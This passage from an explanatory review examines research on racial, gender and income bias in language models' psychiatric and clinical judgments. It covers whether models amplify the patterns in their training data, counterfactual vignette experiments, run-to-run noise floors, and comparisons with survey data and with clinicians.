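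Comparing rankings can show that a model reverses the order of groups in its training text, but it cannot measure amplification. If men made up 55% of the mentions in a corpus and 90% of those in a model's output, they would rank first in both. Ranking by raw counts also favours large groups. Because the official figures are rates, even text that mentioned every patient exactly once would rank the groups differently. *Cross-Care* gives good evidence that models depart from the associations in their training text, but not that they exaggerate them.

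### A clinical model and its hospital notes

Soetan's June 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT is closer to clinical practice. ClinicalBERT is a small model from 2019, made by further training BERT, a general language model, on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "Hispanic male", and left one word blank. The audit compared the probability of words such as "agitated", "confused" and "refused" in the blank for each group with their probability for a White man. Psychiatric notes often use such words, but the audit did not test any diagnosis.

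For each significant difference, Soetan checked whether the word was more or less common in that racial group's notes than in White patients' notes. Of the 32 differences, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the notes, including 12 of the 15 that involved Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model's bias is mostly amplification and did not come from the data.

That conclusion counts a difference as "amplification" even when the model reverses its direction, which is misleading, as the word "refused" shows. It appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in White patients' notes. A model that amplified this pattern would link Black patients with refusing even more strongly than the notes do, but ClinicalBERT gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan still sees harm in this, because the model also gave Black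 patients lower probabilities for "requested" and "agreed", and so tended not to describe them as making decisions of any kind. That may be a fair criticism of the model, but the notes do not contain this pattern.

Under the usual definition, only the 11 differences that went in the same direction as the notes could be amplification, and the audit does not compare their sizes. It shows that ClinicalBERT diverges from its notes, but not whether it amplifies any of the differences in them.

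The numbers also have problems. The tables of significant findings, which Soetan labels complete, list 17 differences instead of 32. Of those 17, 13 are in the opposite direction from the audit's own word rates and 3 are in the same direction. The last cannot be checked because it concerns White women, for whom there is no separate rate.

Some of the 13 findings depend on very small differences. "Agitated" counts as more common in Black patients' notes because its rate was 4.62, compared with 4.38 for White patients. The rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of 4.17, and those for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76, which suggests that one occurrence of a word changed a rate by that much. If so, one more "agitated" in the Hispanic patients' notes would have turned an opposite finding into a matching one.

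Even a well-measured difference between the model's output and the notes would not prove that the bias arose inside the model. BERT was trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on hospital notes, and it may have learned some of its associations from that earlier text. The audit also sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model had that information only where the note itself mentioned race. Soetan acknowledges that phrases like the inserted ones may be rare in the notes. Seshadri and colleagues found the same mismatch between prompts and training text in image generation.

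Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment with hospital notes is the only one of these comparisons to include sentences about a named psychiatric disorder, schizophrenia. Their model's shift towards male words on mental illness also reversed the pattern in the notes. Both models are small and old, and they fill in blanks instead of holding a conversation. Still, neither model's results support the idea that training on clinical notes simply magnifies the patterns in them.

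### From pre-training to a finished chatbot

Most LLM users use a version that, after the first stage of training, was trained further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traces bias about gender and occupation through these stages in OLMo 7B, a small 2024 model whose developers published all of its training data. The study does not directly address illness, but it is the most complete comparison of this kind.

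The team collected up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, OLMo's pre-training text, and counted male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female. The team then had three versions of OLMo write more than three million short texts about people in these jobs, and counted the texts that used words for only one gender.

| | Average change in women's share from Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
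|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 25 points |
| OLMo after pre-training | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After training on example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After training on preferences | +27.1 points | 25 points |

Pre-training amplified the bias. Most occupations already leaned male in Dolma, and the model's texts leaned further that way. Later training reversed the skew, leaving the final version about as skewed as Dolma, but mostly towards women. The swing was larger for healthcare practitioners, a category that includes psychiatrists and therapists. In this category, women's share was 12.6 percentage points below Dolma's after pre-training and 37 points above it in the final version.

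The later training data also leaned male, so the model did not learn this female lean by copying it. In the example answers, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance was 20.4% in the rejected answers and 12.8% in the accepted ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers increased the share of women, but they did not test this by changing the data.

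Part of the swing may come from the prompts rather than from training. The first version cannot follow instructions, so it was given the beginnings of sentences, such as "On a typical day, the nurse". The later versions were asked to describe a particular person who does the job. A model might well use different parts of its training text for each kind of prompt. The team also counted gendered words in Dolma but whole texts in the output, where it left out any text that mentioned both genders. This could exaggerate the lean in the output.

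These results make it more plausible that training against gender stereotypes overcorrected McCalla and colleagues' models, which diagnosed depression less often in women than in men. In OLMo, the stages after pre-training reversed a gender bias by a wide margin. A test of only the final version would have missed the amplification during pre-training, so a chatbot's output is a poor guide to what pre-training did.

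Amplification can also occur inside a model without appearing in its output. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They compared the gender associations of occupations in the model's training data, its internal states, and 250,000 texts that it generated without a prompt. They measured these associations in the internal states with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. Compared with the training data, the internal states were more biased and the generated texts were marginally less biased.

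A clinic that asks a chatbot for a written opinion might therefore see none of the amplification. The risk is greater when a developer builds a depression screener by adding a classifier to a model's internal states and training it on patient data. Bommasani and Liang warn that dormant biases could surface after such training, though they did not test this.

### Training the same model on different text

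All these studies observe existing models and their corpora, so they cannot show for certain that the text caused the output. An experiment can, by training the same kind of model on different text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) did this with three corpora. They assembled HC4, a collection of medical text, mainly from research articles and abstracts. The other two, SlimPajama and FineWeb, consist largely of general web text. HC4 contains 89 billion tokens, so they cut the others to the same size. They then trained three model designs on each corpus, producing nine small models.

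Maslenkova and colleagues tested how readily the models prescribe opioids to patients of different ethnicity, gender and age. This is a treatment decision about pain, not a mental-health assessment, but the same design would work for psychiatric diagnoses. In a more general test, the models completed the openings of Wikipedia passages about people, and a separate program classified each completion as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then compared the results with the original passages.

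The Wikipedia passages differed in sentiment between groups. For example, 12.6% of those about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative, the highest share for any ethnic group, while 44.3% of those about Asian Americans were positive. Most of the models produced less negative text about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia contained, which is attenuation. The models trained on general text kept or increased the high share of positive text about Asian Americans. The same model could therefore attenuate one difference and amplify another.

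Models trained on FineWeb tended to write more positively about every ethnic group, whereas those trained on HC4 wrote more neutrally and showed no significant shift from Wikipedia for either gender. Maslenkova and colleagues think HC4 may be more balanced. A simpler explanation is that the research articles in HC4 are written in a dry style, so a model trained on them will sound neutral about anyone, though it could still assign diagnoses unequally.

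This experiment used Wikipedia as its reference, not the corpus each model had learned from, so it does not measure amplification of the training data either. To measure that, the researchers would also need to count the associations in each corpus. They could then change one association, such as the share of schizophrenia cases that describe a Black patient, retrain the model, and see whether its diagnoses changed by more or less than the text did.

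### What prevents this test on commercial models

Outside researchers cannot make these comparisons for the commercial models that clinics and patients are most likely to use, because the companies do not disclose their training data. This is why Hansen and colleagues had to use RedPajama. Chen and colleagues excluded models available only through a company's online service, since most such services provide neither the model's parameters nor the raw scores that their method needs.

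In addition to the pre-training text, researchers would need the example answers and preference data, because OLMo's bias changed direction in the later stages of training. Even developers who release a model's parameters often keep these private, as Meta did with the preference data for the chat version of Llama 2. Copyright is another obstacle. Maslenkova and colleagues wanted HC4 to be public, but licences allowed them to release only part of it.

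A company could still run the comparison itself and publish the counts without the text. This would take modest computing power. Chen and colleagues processed The Pile on a single 64-core machine in about 72 hours per run, and their counts are public. A table of how often each psychiatric diagnosis appears near words for each group, in both the pre-training text and the later training data, would give outside researchers a baseline for the model's diagnoses. The researchers would have to trust the company's counting and match the wording of their vignettes to the text behind the counts.

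## Experiments that change only the patient's identity

Researchers can test, without seeing a model's training data, whether it uses a patient's race or sex. Much of the evidence on commercial models comes from counterfactual vignettes. These isolate the effect of stated identity well, but they cannot show amplification without an outside reference.

### How a vignette experiment works

Some researchers invent the patient's case, often with an LLM's help, and others take cases from journals, clinical training books or real records. Invented cases may be tidier than real ones. Published cases may be in the model's training data, so the model may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out, which gives the patient's identity less chance to affect the answer.

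These experiments keep the clinical content the same and change only the patient's identity. The simplest way is to add a label, such as "identifies as Black". A name looks more natural in a medical record, but it can also suggest age or class. Rewriting the patient's own words in another dialect comes closest to what a chatbot would receive, but it changes many words, so it is harder to be sure that race caused any difference in the model's assessment.

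Even labels can introduce unintended differences between versions of a case. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a testing kit for clinical agents, which are LLMs that work through a case in several steps. In an earlier design, the description of patients with limited English also differed in form from the other descriptions. The kit now mentions every attribute in every version and matches the word counts. It also includes one control version with a sham attribute and another with a rare word. If a meaningless label changes the answers as much as "Black" does, the effect probably has little to do with race.

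Asking for a single diagnosis can also enlarge a gap between groups in borderline cases, as McCalla and colleagues acknowledge about their own study, but it can hide one in clear cases. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* varied a patient's history of trauma instead of identity. ChatGPT rated obsessive-compulsive disorder at about 6.9 out of 7 regardless of the history, but its rating for post-traumatic stress disorder rose from 1.0 without trauma to 5.1 after sexual trauma. A test that recorded only the top-rated diagnosis would have found no difference.

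Finally, the researchers run every version, preferably several times, and fit a statistical model to the answers, usually a logistic regression. It estimates how much each attribute multiplies the odds of a given answer when the other attributes stay the same. If the study covers several LLMs, the regression can give each its own baseline, since some diagnose depression more often than others regardless of the patient's identity.

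### Ten models and an ambiguous eating disorder

McCalla and colleagues varied six attributes: sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, fluency in English, and whether the patient lived in a city. The combinations made 192 patients. They described each patient in three writing styles, each with a clear and an ambiguous version of the illness, for a total of 1,152 vignettes. They gave every vignette to ten models. Of the 11,520 answers, 14 were missing or faulty.

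In one clear case, the patient skips most meals, counts every calorie and still fears gaining weight after medical warnings. The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases. They diagnosed it in 23.6% of the ambiguous cases on average, ranging from 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 45.6% for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and cheaper model from the same company.

The table shows the diagnoses in the ambiguous cases, averaged over the ten models. "Latine" is the paper's gender-neutral word for people of Latin American origin. The depression figure for Asian patients is derived from the other averages.

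| Patient | Anorexia | Depression | Compared with the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% | Baseline for race |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% | Anorexia matches, depression is the reverse |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% | Anorexia matches |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% | Anorexia is the reverse |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% | Baseline for sex |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% | Both are the reverse |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% | Baseline for income |
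| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% | Anorexia matches the stereotype |

The income result fits the common belief that anorexia is an illness of the rich. The evidence that clinicians act on this belief is weaker, since Sonneville and Lipson found no clear difference in diagnosis by family wealth. If the models had only learned and exaggerated clinicians' habits, their differences between patient groups should all go in the same direction as clinicians', but about half do not.

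The size of the racial gap in depression is easy to misread. The raw odds ratio for Black and White patients is

(0.62 / 0.38) / (0.248 / 0.752) ≈ 4.95

McCalla and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.09. This is higher than the pooled figure because pooling models with different baseline rates moves the odds ratio towards 1. Suppose one model diagnoses depression in 10% of White patients and 40% of Black patients, and another in 50% and 86%. The odds ratio is about 6 in each model, but the pooled rates are 30% and 63%, which give an odds ratio of about 4. The paper's regression instead estimates the ratio within a typical model, with the patient's other attributes held constant. Imbalance between the groups does not explain the difference, because the design gave every group the same mix of ages, incomes and so on.

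The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, which is wrong as a statement about rates, since 62% is 2.5 times 24.8%. The gap is still very large, and it appeared in all ten models, with odds ratios from 2.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 11.72 in Mistral's larger model. The sex gap was less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Mistral model diagnosed anorexia more often in women, while most of the others diagnosed it more often in men.

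### No depression in White women

White women received no depression diagnoses, the most extreme of several differences between the sexes. The other rates below are estimates based on the paper's averages and its odds ratios for men.

| Depression diagnoses | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | about half | none |
| Black | about a third | about nine in ten |
| Latine | more than nine in ten | about half |
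| Asian | less than a fifth | less than a fifth |

The headline gap between Black and White patients therefore comes entirely from the women.

By the same kind of estimate, only about 16% of the answers for White women were anorexia. The rest must have been either avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder (a refusal of food without concern about weight) or rarer answers that the researchers grouped as "other", which included further eating disorders such as atypical anorexia. The models may therefore still have followed the stereotype of the White woman with an eating disorder, but chosen a different eating disorder. If so, the finding that they diagnosed anorexia less often in women would be misleading. Breaking down the answers other than anorexia by race and sex together would test this, but the paper's main results do not include that breakdown.

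An error in the materials could also explain the result. It is surprising that ten models of different sizes, from five companies, all never diagnosed depression in White women but diagnosed it in most Black women. A single word in the opening line could in principle cause this, but so could a script that attached a different clinical text to some patients. McCalla and colleagues report that a script assembled the vignettes and that the wording matched character for character within each pair. They do not report checking whether the absence of depression diagnoses in White women was an error. The vignettes are public, so comparing the texts for White women with all the others would be a simple check, and without it an error is neither shown nor ruled out.

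The paper's examples of ambiguous text are also inconsistent. In some of the quoted phrases, patients seem preoccupied with monitoring what they eat and worry about gaining weight. In the one full example, the patient denies any preoccupation with food or weight, has no body-image problem, and became withdrawn after a stressful event. The phrases may come from different writing styles. The difference matters because McCalla and colleagues treat a shift from anorexia to depression as a missed eating disorder. Depression looks like the more reasonable diagnosis for the patient in the full example, so the groups who rarely received that diagnosis may have had the worse assessment.

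The paper indicates that all the patients in each style shared one text. If so, the ambiguous half of the experiment used only three clinical descriptions. The confidence intervals are narrow because the models gave thousands of answers, but they do not show how the models would respond to other descriptions.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

An LLM can give different answers to the same text, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the patient's identity changes, but some of those flips would have happened even if the identity had stayed the same.

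Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a clinical agent's decisions change when the case stays the same. They gave the agent 16 invented cases, ran each one ten times, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons, a rate they call the instability floor. The floor ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its maker predicted it. None of the decisions was a psychiatric diagnosis, so the floor for those could be higher or lower.

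A flip rate of 8% would thus mean very little for a model whose floor is 8.7%. It would not show that the model was fair, either. For a yes-or-no decision,

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model refers a patient for psychiatric assessment 30% of the time under the label "White" and 40% of the time under "Black". Two runs with the White label will disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two runs with the Black label 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, an average of 45%. If a researcher runs each version once, the expected flip rate between labels is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%. The ten-point gap in referrals raises the flip rate by only one percentage point, which an audit would struggle to detect.

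The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, the model refers only the Black version in 28% of pairs and only the White version in 18%. If race had no effect, the two figures would differ only by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a paired test that counts the flips in each direction. With enough cases, this test needs only one run of each version, but showing that identity affected a particular patient's result requires many runs of both.

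Researchers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature 0, three of the four models that the team ran on local machines gave the same answer every time they were given the same case, but a model accessed through a company's online service did not. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut the main model's noise floor by 39%. An audit therefore has to measure the noise floor with the same settings that the clinic will use.

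McCalla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. They later repeated 192 vignettes at both 0 and 0.1 on eight of the models, and the diagnoses agreed 97.5% of the time. Half of those vignettes were clear cases, where the answer hardly ever varies, so disagreement on the ambiguous ones may have been as high as 5%. Random variation of that size cannot explain a gap of 37 points averaged over more than a thousand answers per group. The repeat runs do not rule out an error in the vignettes, because it would recur on every run.

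### Referrals for mental-health assessment

In another group of experiments, models assess whether a patient with a physical complaint also needs a mental-health assessment. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases, with complaints such as chest or abdominal pain. They gave each case to nine other models, including GPT-4o, without a label and with each of 23 identity labels. The models answered questions about urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment.

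The labels affected answers about mental-health assessment far more than answers to the other three questions. The average difference from the unlabelled patient was 25% for the most affected model, Qwen-2-72B, and 2.2% for the least affected, Gemma-2-9B. On those other three questions, no model's average exceeded 2.4%. When the researchers pooled the models' results, the labels that significantly raised referrals were bisexual, gay or lesbian, transgender and homeless. No racial label did, although Black patients were slightly more likely to get an urgent rating.

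According to the paper, LGBTQIA+ patients received the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients or patients without a label, and homeless patients 41% more often. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental-health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not when the patient had no label. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment.

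In four of the paper's five examples, the same models also changed their recommendation for that patient when the label was "heterosexual". An emergency note rarely mentions that a patient is straight, so a model may treat any mention of sexuality as relevant to the case. The heterosexual label is therefore a better baseline than no label. The average gap remained against that baseline too, so the mere mention of sexuality does not explain most of it.

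*Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study in April 2025. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study*, it used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, and compared the models' answers with a physician baseline and with each model's answers for unlabelled patients. This version produced the widely repeated finding that models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients. TechTarget's wording is "than clinically indicated", which fits the physician baseline. The figure does not compare these patients with heterosexual patients.

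The two figures may be compatible, because ratios can be very large when the baseline is small. If assessment was appropriate for 6% of patients, for example, a rise of 32 percentage points would take the rate to 38%, more than six times as high. The baseline is probably low, since most people with chest pain or a strained back do not need a psychiatric assessment.

The problem persisted in the next generation of models. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. The abstract does not give GPT-5's rate for unlabelled patients, so the gap between them and these groups could have narrowed if GPT-5 recommended screening for nearly everybody. However, the researchers report no improvement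 over GPT-4o in how much the label changed the model's decisions. GPT-5 was available by October 2025, so even this test used a model well behind those in use in December 2026.

Effects were smaller in outpatient cases. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented patients with bowel complaints. The models saw each patient without a sociodemographic label and with each of 33 labels, and gave 136,000 answers in total. The odds of a mental-health referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for unlabelled patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, and 1.49 times as high for patients on low incomes. If the models referred 30% of unlabelled patients, they would refer about 39% of a group with an odds ratio of 1.5.

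Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, found the opposite for some of the same labels. They gave twelve models 100 invented emergency cases of dizziness and ran every combination ten times, for 2.04 million answers. When the cause was unclear, the rate of referral for mental-health care was 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients than for unlabelled patients. The differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information.

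Some of the same researchers ran both studies with similar methods, so a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain the reversal. The complaint, the exact questions and the models all differed, and any of them could be responsible. As in McCalla and colleagues' experiment, labels mattered most in ambiguous cases. Ambiguity seems to predict how much identity can change an answer, but not in which direction.

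It is also hard to decide whether referring a group too often is worse than referring it too rarely. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so a model that refers them more often may catch illness that a busy emergency doctor would miss, but it may also lead staff to mistake a heart problem for anxiety. The experiments count recommendations and do not follow what happens to patients.

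### Diagnosis, treatment and severity

Studies of psychiatric cases have often found much smaller effects on diagnosis than McCalla and colleagues did. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, gave ten cases covering five diagnoses to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a small medical model based on Llama 3. Each case had three versions: one did not indicate race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3.

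The diagnoses showed little bias, with most scores at 1.5 or below, according to the summary *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. But the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

Treatment may be more exposed to bias than diagnosis because a case can point to one diagnosis and still allow many reasonable plans. This result could therefore be another effect of ambiguity. The evidence is thin, though, because each model apparently answered each version of a case only once. The psychologists rated 120 answers, which is one for each combination of ten cases, four models and three versions. Some differences between versions may have been the ordinary variation that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. The ratings were also subjective, and raters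 who compare the versions of a case can often tell which one mentions race.

Pendse and colleagues used a larger set of 97 training cases based on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* and changed the names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models they tested, gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Here too, its overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients.

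That measure ignores wrong diagnoses given alongside a right one, and GPT-4o added diagnoses that were not in the answer key in 70.3% of cases. Some of these extra diagnoses varied by race. Only patients of colour received "cultural bereavement" or antisocial behaviour, and the word "disruptive" appeared more often for Black men. The first finding may be partly chance, because most of the 39 groups were probably people of colour, and a diagnosis that the model gave only a few times could easily have gone to no White patients. Even so, the measure would score two patients the same if both received the correct diagnosis but only one was also given a label for bad behaviour.

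Ito and colleagues also found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups, according to the systematic review by Omar and colleagues. But accuracy on cases with an agreed answer is a weak test of prejudice. The ten models that McCalla and colleagues tested would have passed it easily on the clear anorexia cases.

Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues studied severity instead of diagnosis in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (2025). They took 30 published cases of anorexia or bulimia and wrote four versions of each, varying whether the patient was a man or a woman and whether the patient lived with a male or female partner. In late 2023, they asked ChatGPT-4 to assess the patient as a psychologist would by filling in two questionnaires, one on eating-disorder symptoms and one on quality of life. They repeated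 this three times.

The symptom scores were almost the same for men and women (5.65 and 5.61) and for heterosexual and gay patients (5.63 and 5.62). The scale stops at 6, so scores for these severe cases had little room to differ. On the mental part of the quality-of-life questionnaire, men scored 12.8 and women 15.1, where a lower score means worse wellbeing. Schnepper and colleagues know of no evidence that men with eating disorders really fare worse. Of the six effects tested, only this one was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.04), so it could well be chance. Sexual orientation made no clear difference to either score, although it had a large effect on referrals in the emergency cases.

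They also tried MentaLLaMA, a smaller model trained for mental-health analysis, but it did not give reliable results.

### Summaries of real care notes

Nearly all these experiments used invented or published cases. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) instead used real notes that social workers in London had written about older people's needs. Rickman used Llama 3 to produce a version of each note with the person's gender changed. He discarded notes that would not make sense after the change, such as those about a mastectomy, and checked that the sentences in each pair still matched. This left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

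The task was to summarize notes, not to diagnose, but a summary can affect who gets help. Gemma, a small Google model from 2024, used 8% more words related to mental health in the summaries about men (3,623) than in those about women (3,351). It also described men's physical problems more often and more bluntly. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man was receiving care under the Mental Health Act, the law that governs compulsory psychiatric treatment in England, but wrote only that a specialist nurse managed the woman's care. Rickman found very few invented diagnoses, so Gemma was mostly leaving out facts that were in the women's notes.

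Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or individual words. Its counts of mental-health words were 2,912 for men and 2,930 for women. Two models of similar size and age therefore behaved quite differently on the same notes. However, Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which may have made them easier for it to summarise evenly. The result may also not carry over to other kinds of text. Rickman cites another team's work that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia material.

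## Model output compared with population rates and with clinicians

Vignette experiments alone cannot show whether a model's outputs differ more between groups than real patients or clinicians' decisions do. Researchers test this by comparing models with population surveys, or with professionals who read the same cases. Few have done so in psychiatry, and their results do not show that models generally amplify group differences.

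Population rates are the better reference when a model invents or simulates patients, because those patients should resemble the real population. When a model assesses one person, the answer should depend mostly on that person's symptoms, so clinicians are the better reference.

### Simulated patients and a national survey

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, prompted four models to fill in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire as a person of a given race, gender identity, income and relationship status would. Keough described each of the 120 resulting groups in two wordings, one like a clinic's intake form and one like a self-description, and ran each description 30 times per model, for 28,800 responses in total. The descriptions contained no symptoms, and the prompt told the models to rely on how likely symptoms were for that group in the United States.

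Keough compared the answers with those American adults gave to the same eight questions in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey between 2005 and 2018. The survey did not record whether people were transgender, so the main comparison leaves out the half of the responses that simulated transgender people.

The models' scores were too high for every group, by between 2.75 points for people on high incomes and 5.48 for people on low incomes. Because the errors differed in size, they changed the gaps between groups. Black adults averaged 3.24 in the survey and 7.01 in the simulation, an error of 3.77 points. White adults averaged 2.91 in the survey and 7.15 in the simulation, an error of 4.24 points. Black adults therefore scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey but 0.14 points lower in the simulation. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups.

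| Gap in average PHQ-8 score | Survey | Simulation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.14 | Reversal, but close to zero |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.04 | Gap disappears |
| White minus Asian | +0.75 | +1.07 | Amplification, but uncertain |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 | Slight attenuation |
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 | Amplification |
| Low income and on Medicaid, minus high income | +3.29 | +4.75 | Smaller amplification |

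The results of this one study thus include reversal, attenuation and amplification, but some are firmer than others. The simulated gap between Black and White people is clearly different from the survey's, though not from zero. The change in the sex gap is well within the margin of error, so it could equally be called reproduction.

The models also disagreed on race, which the averages don't show. Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 gave Black people lower scores than White people, by 0.39 and 0.56 points. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini gave them higher scores, by about 0.21 and 0.22 points, a difference in the right direction but too small. None of the four amplified the Black–White gap. GPT-4o-mini shrank the White–Asian gap, DeepSeek-V3 came close to reproducing it, and the other two roughly doubled it.

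Income produced the clearest amplification, most of it between low and middle incomes. The gap between those two groups was 1.13 points in the population and 3.46 in the model output, while the gap between middle and high incomes was 0.89 in the population and 1.29 in the output. Part of the reason may be that the low-income description also said the person was on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Disability is one route into Medicaid, and people enrolled in it have more symptoms than others with equally low incomes. When Keough used low-income survey respondents who were also on Medicaid, the model's excess in the gap between low and high incomes fell from 2.73 points to 1.46.

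Even this result depends on measuring the gap in points rather than as a ratio. The low-income average is 1.91 times the high-income average in the survey and 1.95 times in the simulation, so the models came close to reproducing the ratio. With the Medicaid match, the survey's ratio is 2.48, so the models attenuated it. The models may have multiplied everybody's score by a little over two, though this does not fit the middle-income group, whose score rose by less. The difference in points still has practical consequences, because the usual threshold for probable depression is a fixed score of 10. Simulated people on low incomes scored 9.73 on average, while most real adults on low incomes score 4 or less.

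### What the simulation leaves out

Keough's models simulated people from demographic labels alone, whereas a model assessing a patient in a clinic would also have the patient's own account, which might outweigh the labels. The simulation shows what a model associates with a group when it has no other information. Those associations probably matter most when a patient's symptoms are ambiguous, but the study did not test this.

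Keough also chose cheap models, because a company generating thousands of patients would probably use them. Keough ran them in December 2025 and January 2026, when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were already old. The results are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

Some of the inflation may come from the comparison itself. The prompt described a "standardized patient", and people in clinics have more symptoms than the general public. Keough estimates that about half of the overall excess would remain if the comparison were with an ordinary primary-care caseload. Interviewers also asked the survey questions aloud, which may have made people less willing to admit to symptoms. If these problems apply equally to every group, they affect the overall level more than the gaps between groups.

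The simulated patients' scores were also too alike. Of the simulated patients, 55.3% scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15.4% of adults in the survey. None of the 14,400 responses in the main comparison reached the severe range, although about 85 would have at the survey's rate. An LLM that tends to give a typical answer will cluster scores in this way, which can shrink some gaps and exaggerate others.

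Checking the cases one at a time would not reveal these problems. Keough applied a diagnostic rule that a person with a high score must report substantial low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the high-scoring responses satisfied it. Some developers use simulated patients to train or test other software. A depression screener could pass a test on these patients without being tested on a severe case, and an audit using them might find no racial gap because the simulation had removed it.

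There was no reference for transgender people. The models gave transgender women an average of 10.14, compared with 7.41 for other women, and transgender men 9.93, compared with 6.57 for other men. The increase ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini-3-Flash. An American health survey asked about both gender identity and PHQ-8 symptoms in 2022, but no public file contains both sets of answers, so nobody outside the government can say whether the models exaggerated a real difference, or by how much.

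### Invented cases of disease

The best-known comparison with population figures is older and concerns physical illness. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write 1,000 descriptions of patients with each of 18 diseases. They compared these invented patients with published estimates of who has each disease in the United States. Hansen and colleagues later compared the same patients with web text.

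GPT-4 often exaggerated real differences. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black people and in women, but GPT-4 made 97% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 81% Black women. Of its rheumatoid arthritis patients, 97% were women. It also created differences where there were none. For example, most of its patients with COVID-19 or colon cancer were men.

Asking a model to invent patients is especially likely to produce amplification, because the model describes one patient at a time and can pick the most typical one every time. Each description is reasonable by itself, so the exaggeration appears only when the descriptions are counted together. A model could exaggerate in this way and still diagnose real patients evenly.

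Zack and colleagues tried to correct the pattern by asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, but this made little difference. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease. An instruction against prejudice can therefore replace one distortion with another, as the later stages of training seem to have done with gender in OLMo.

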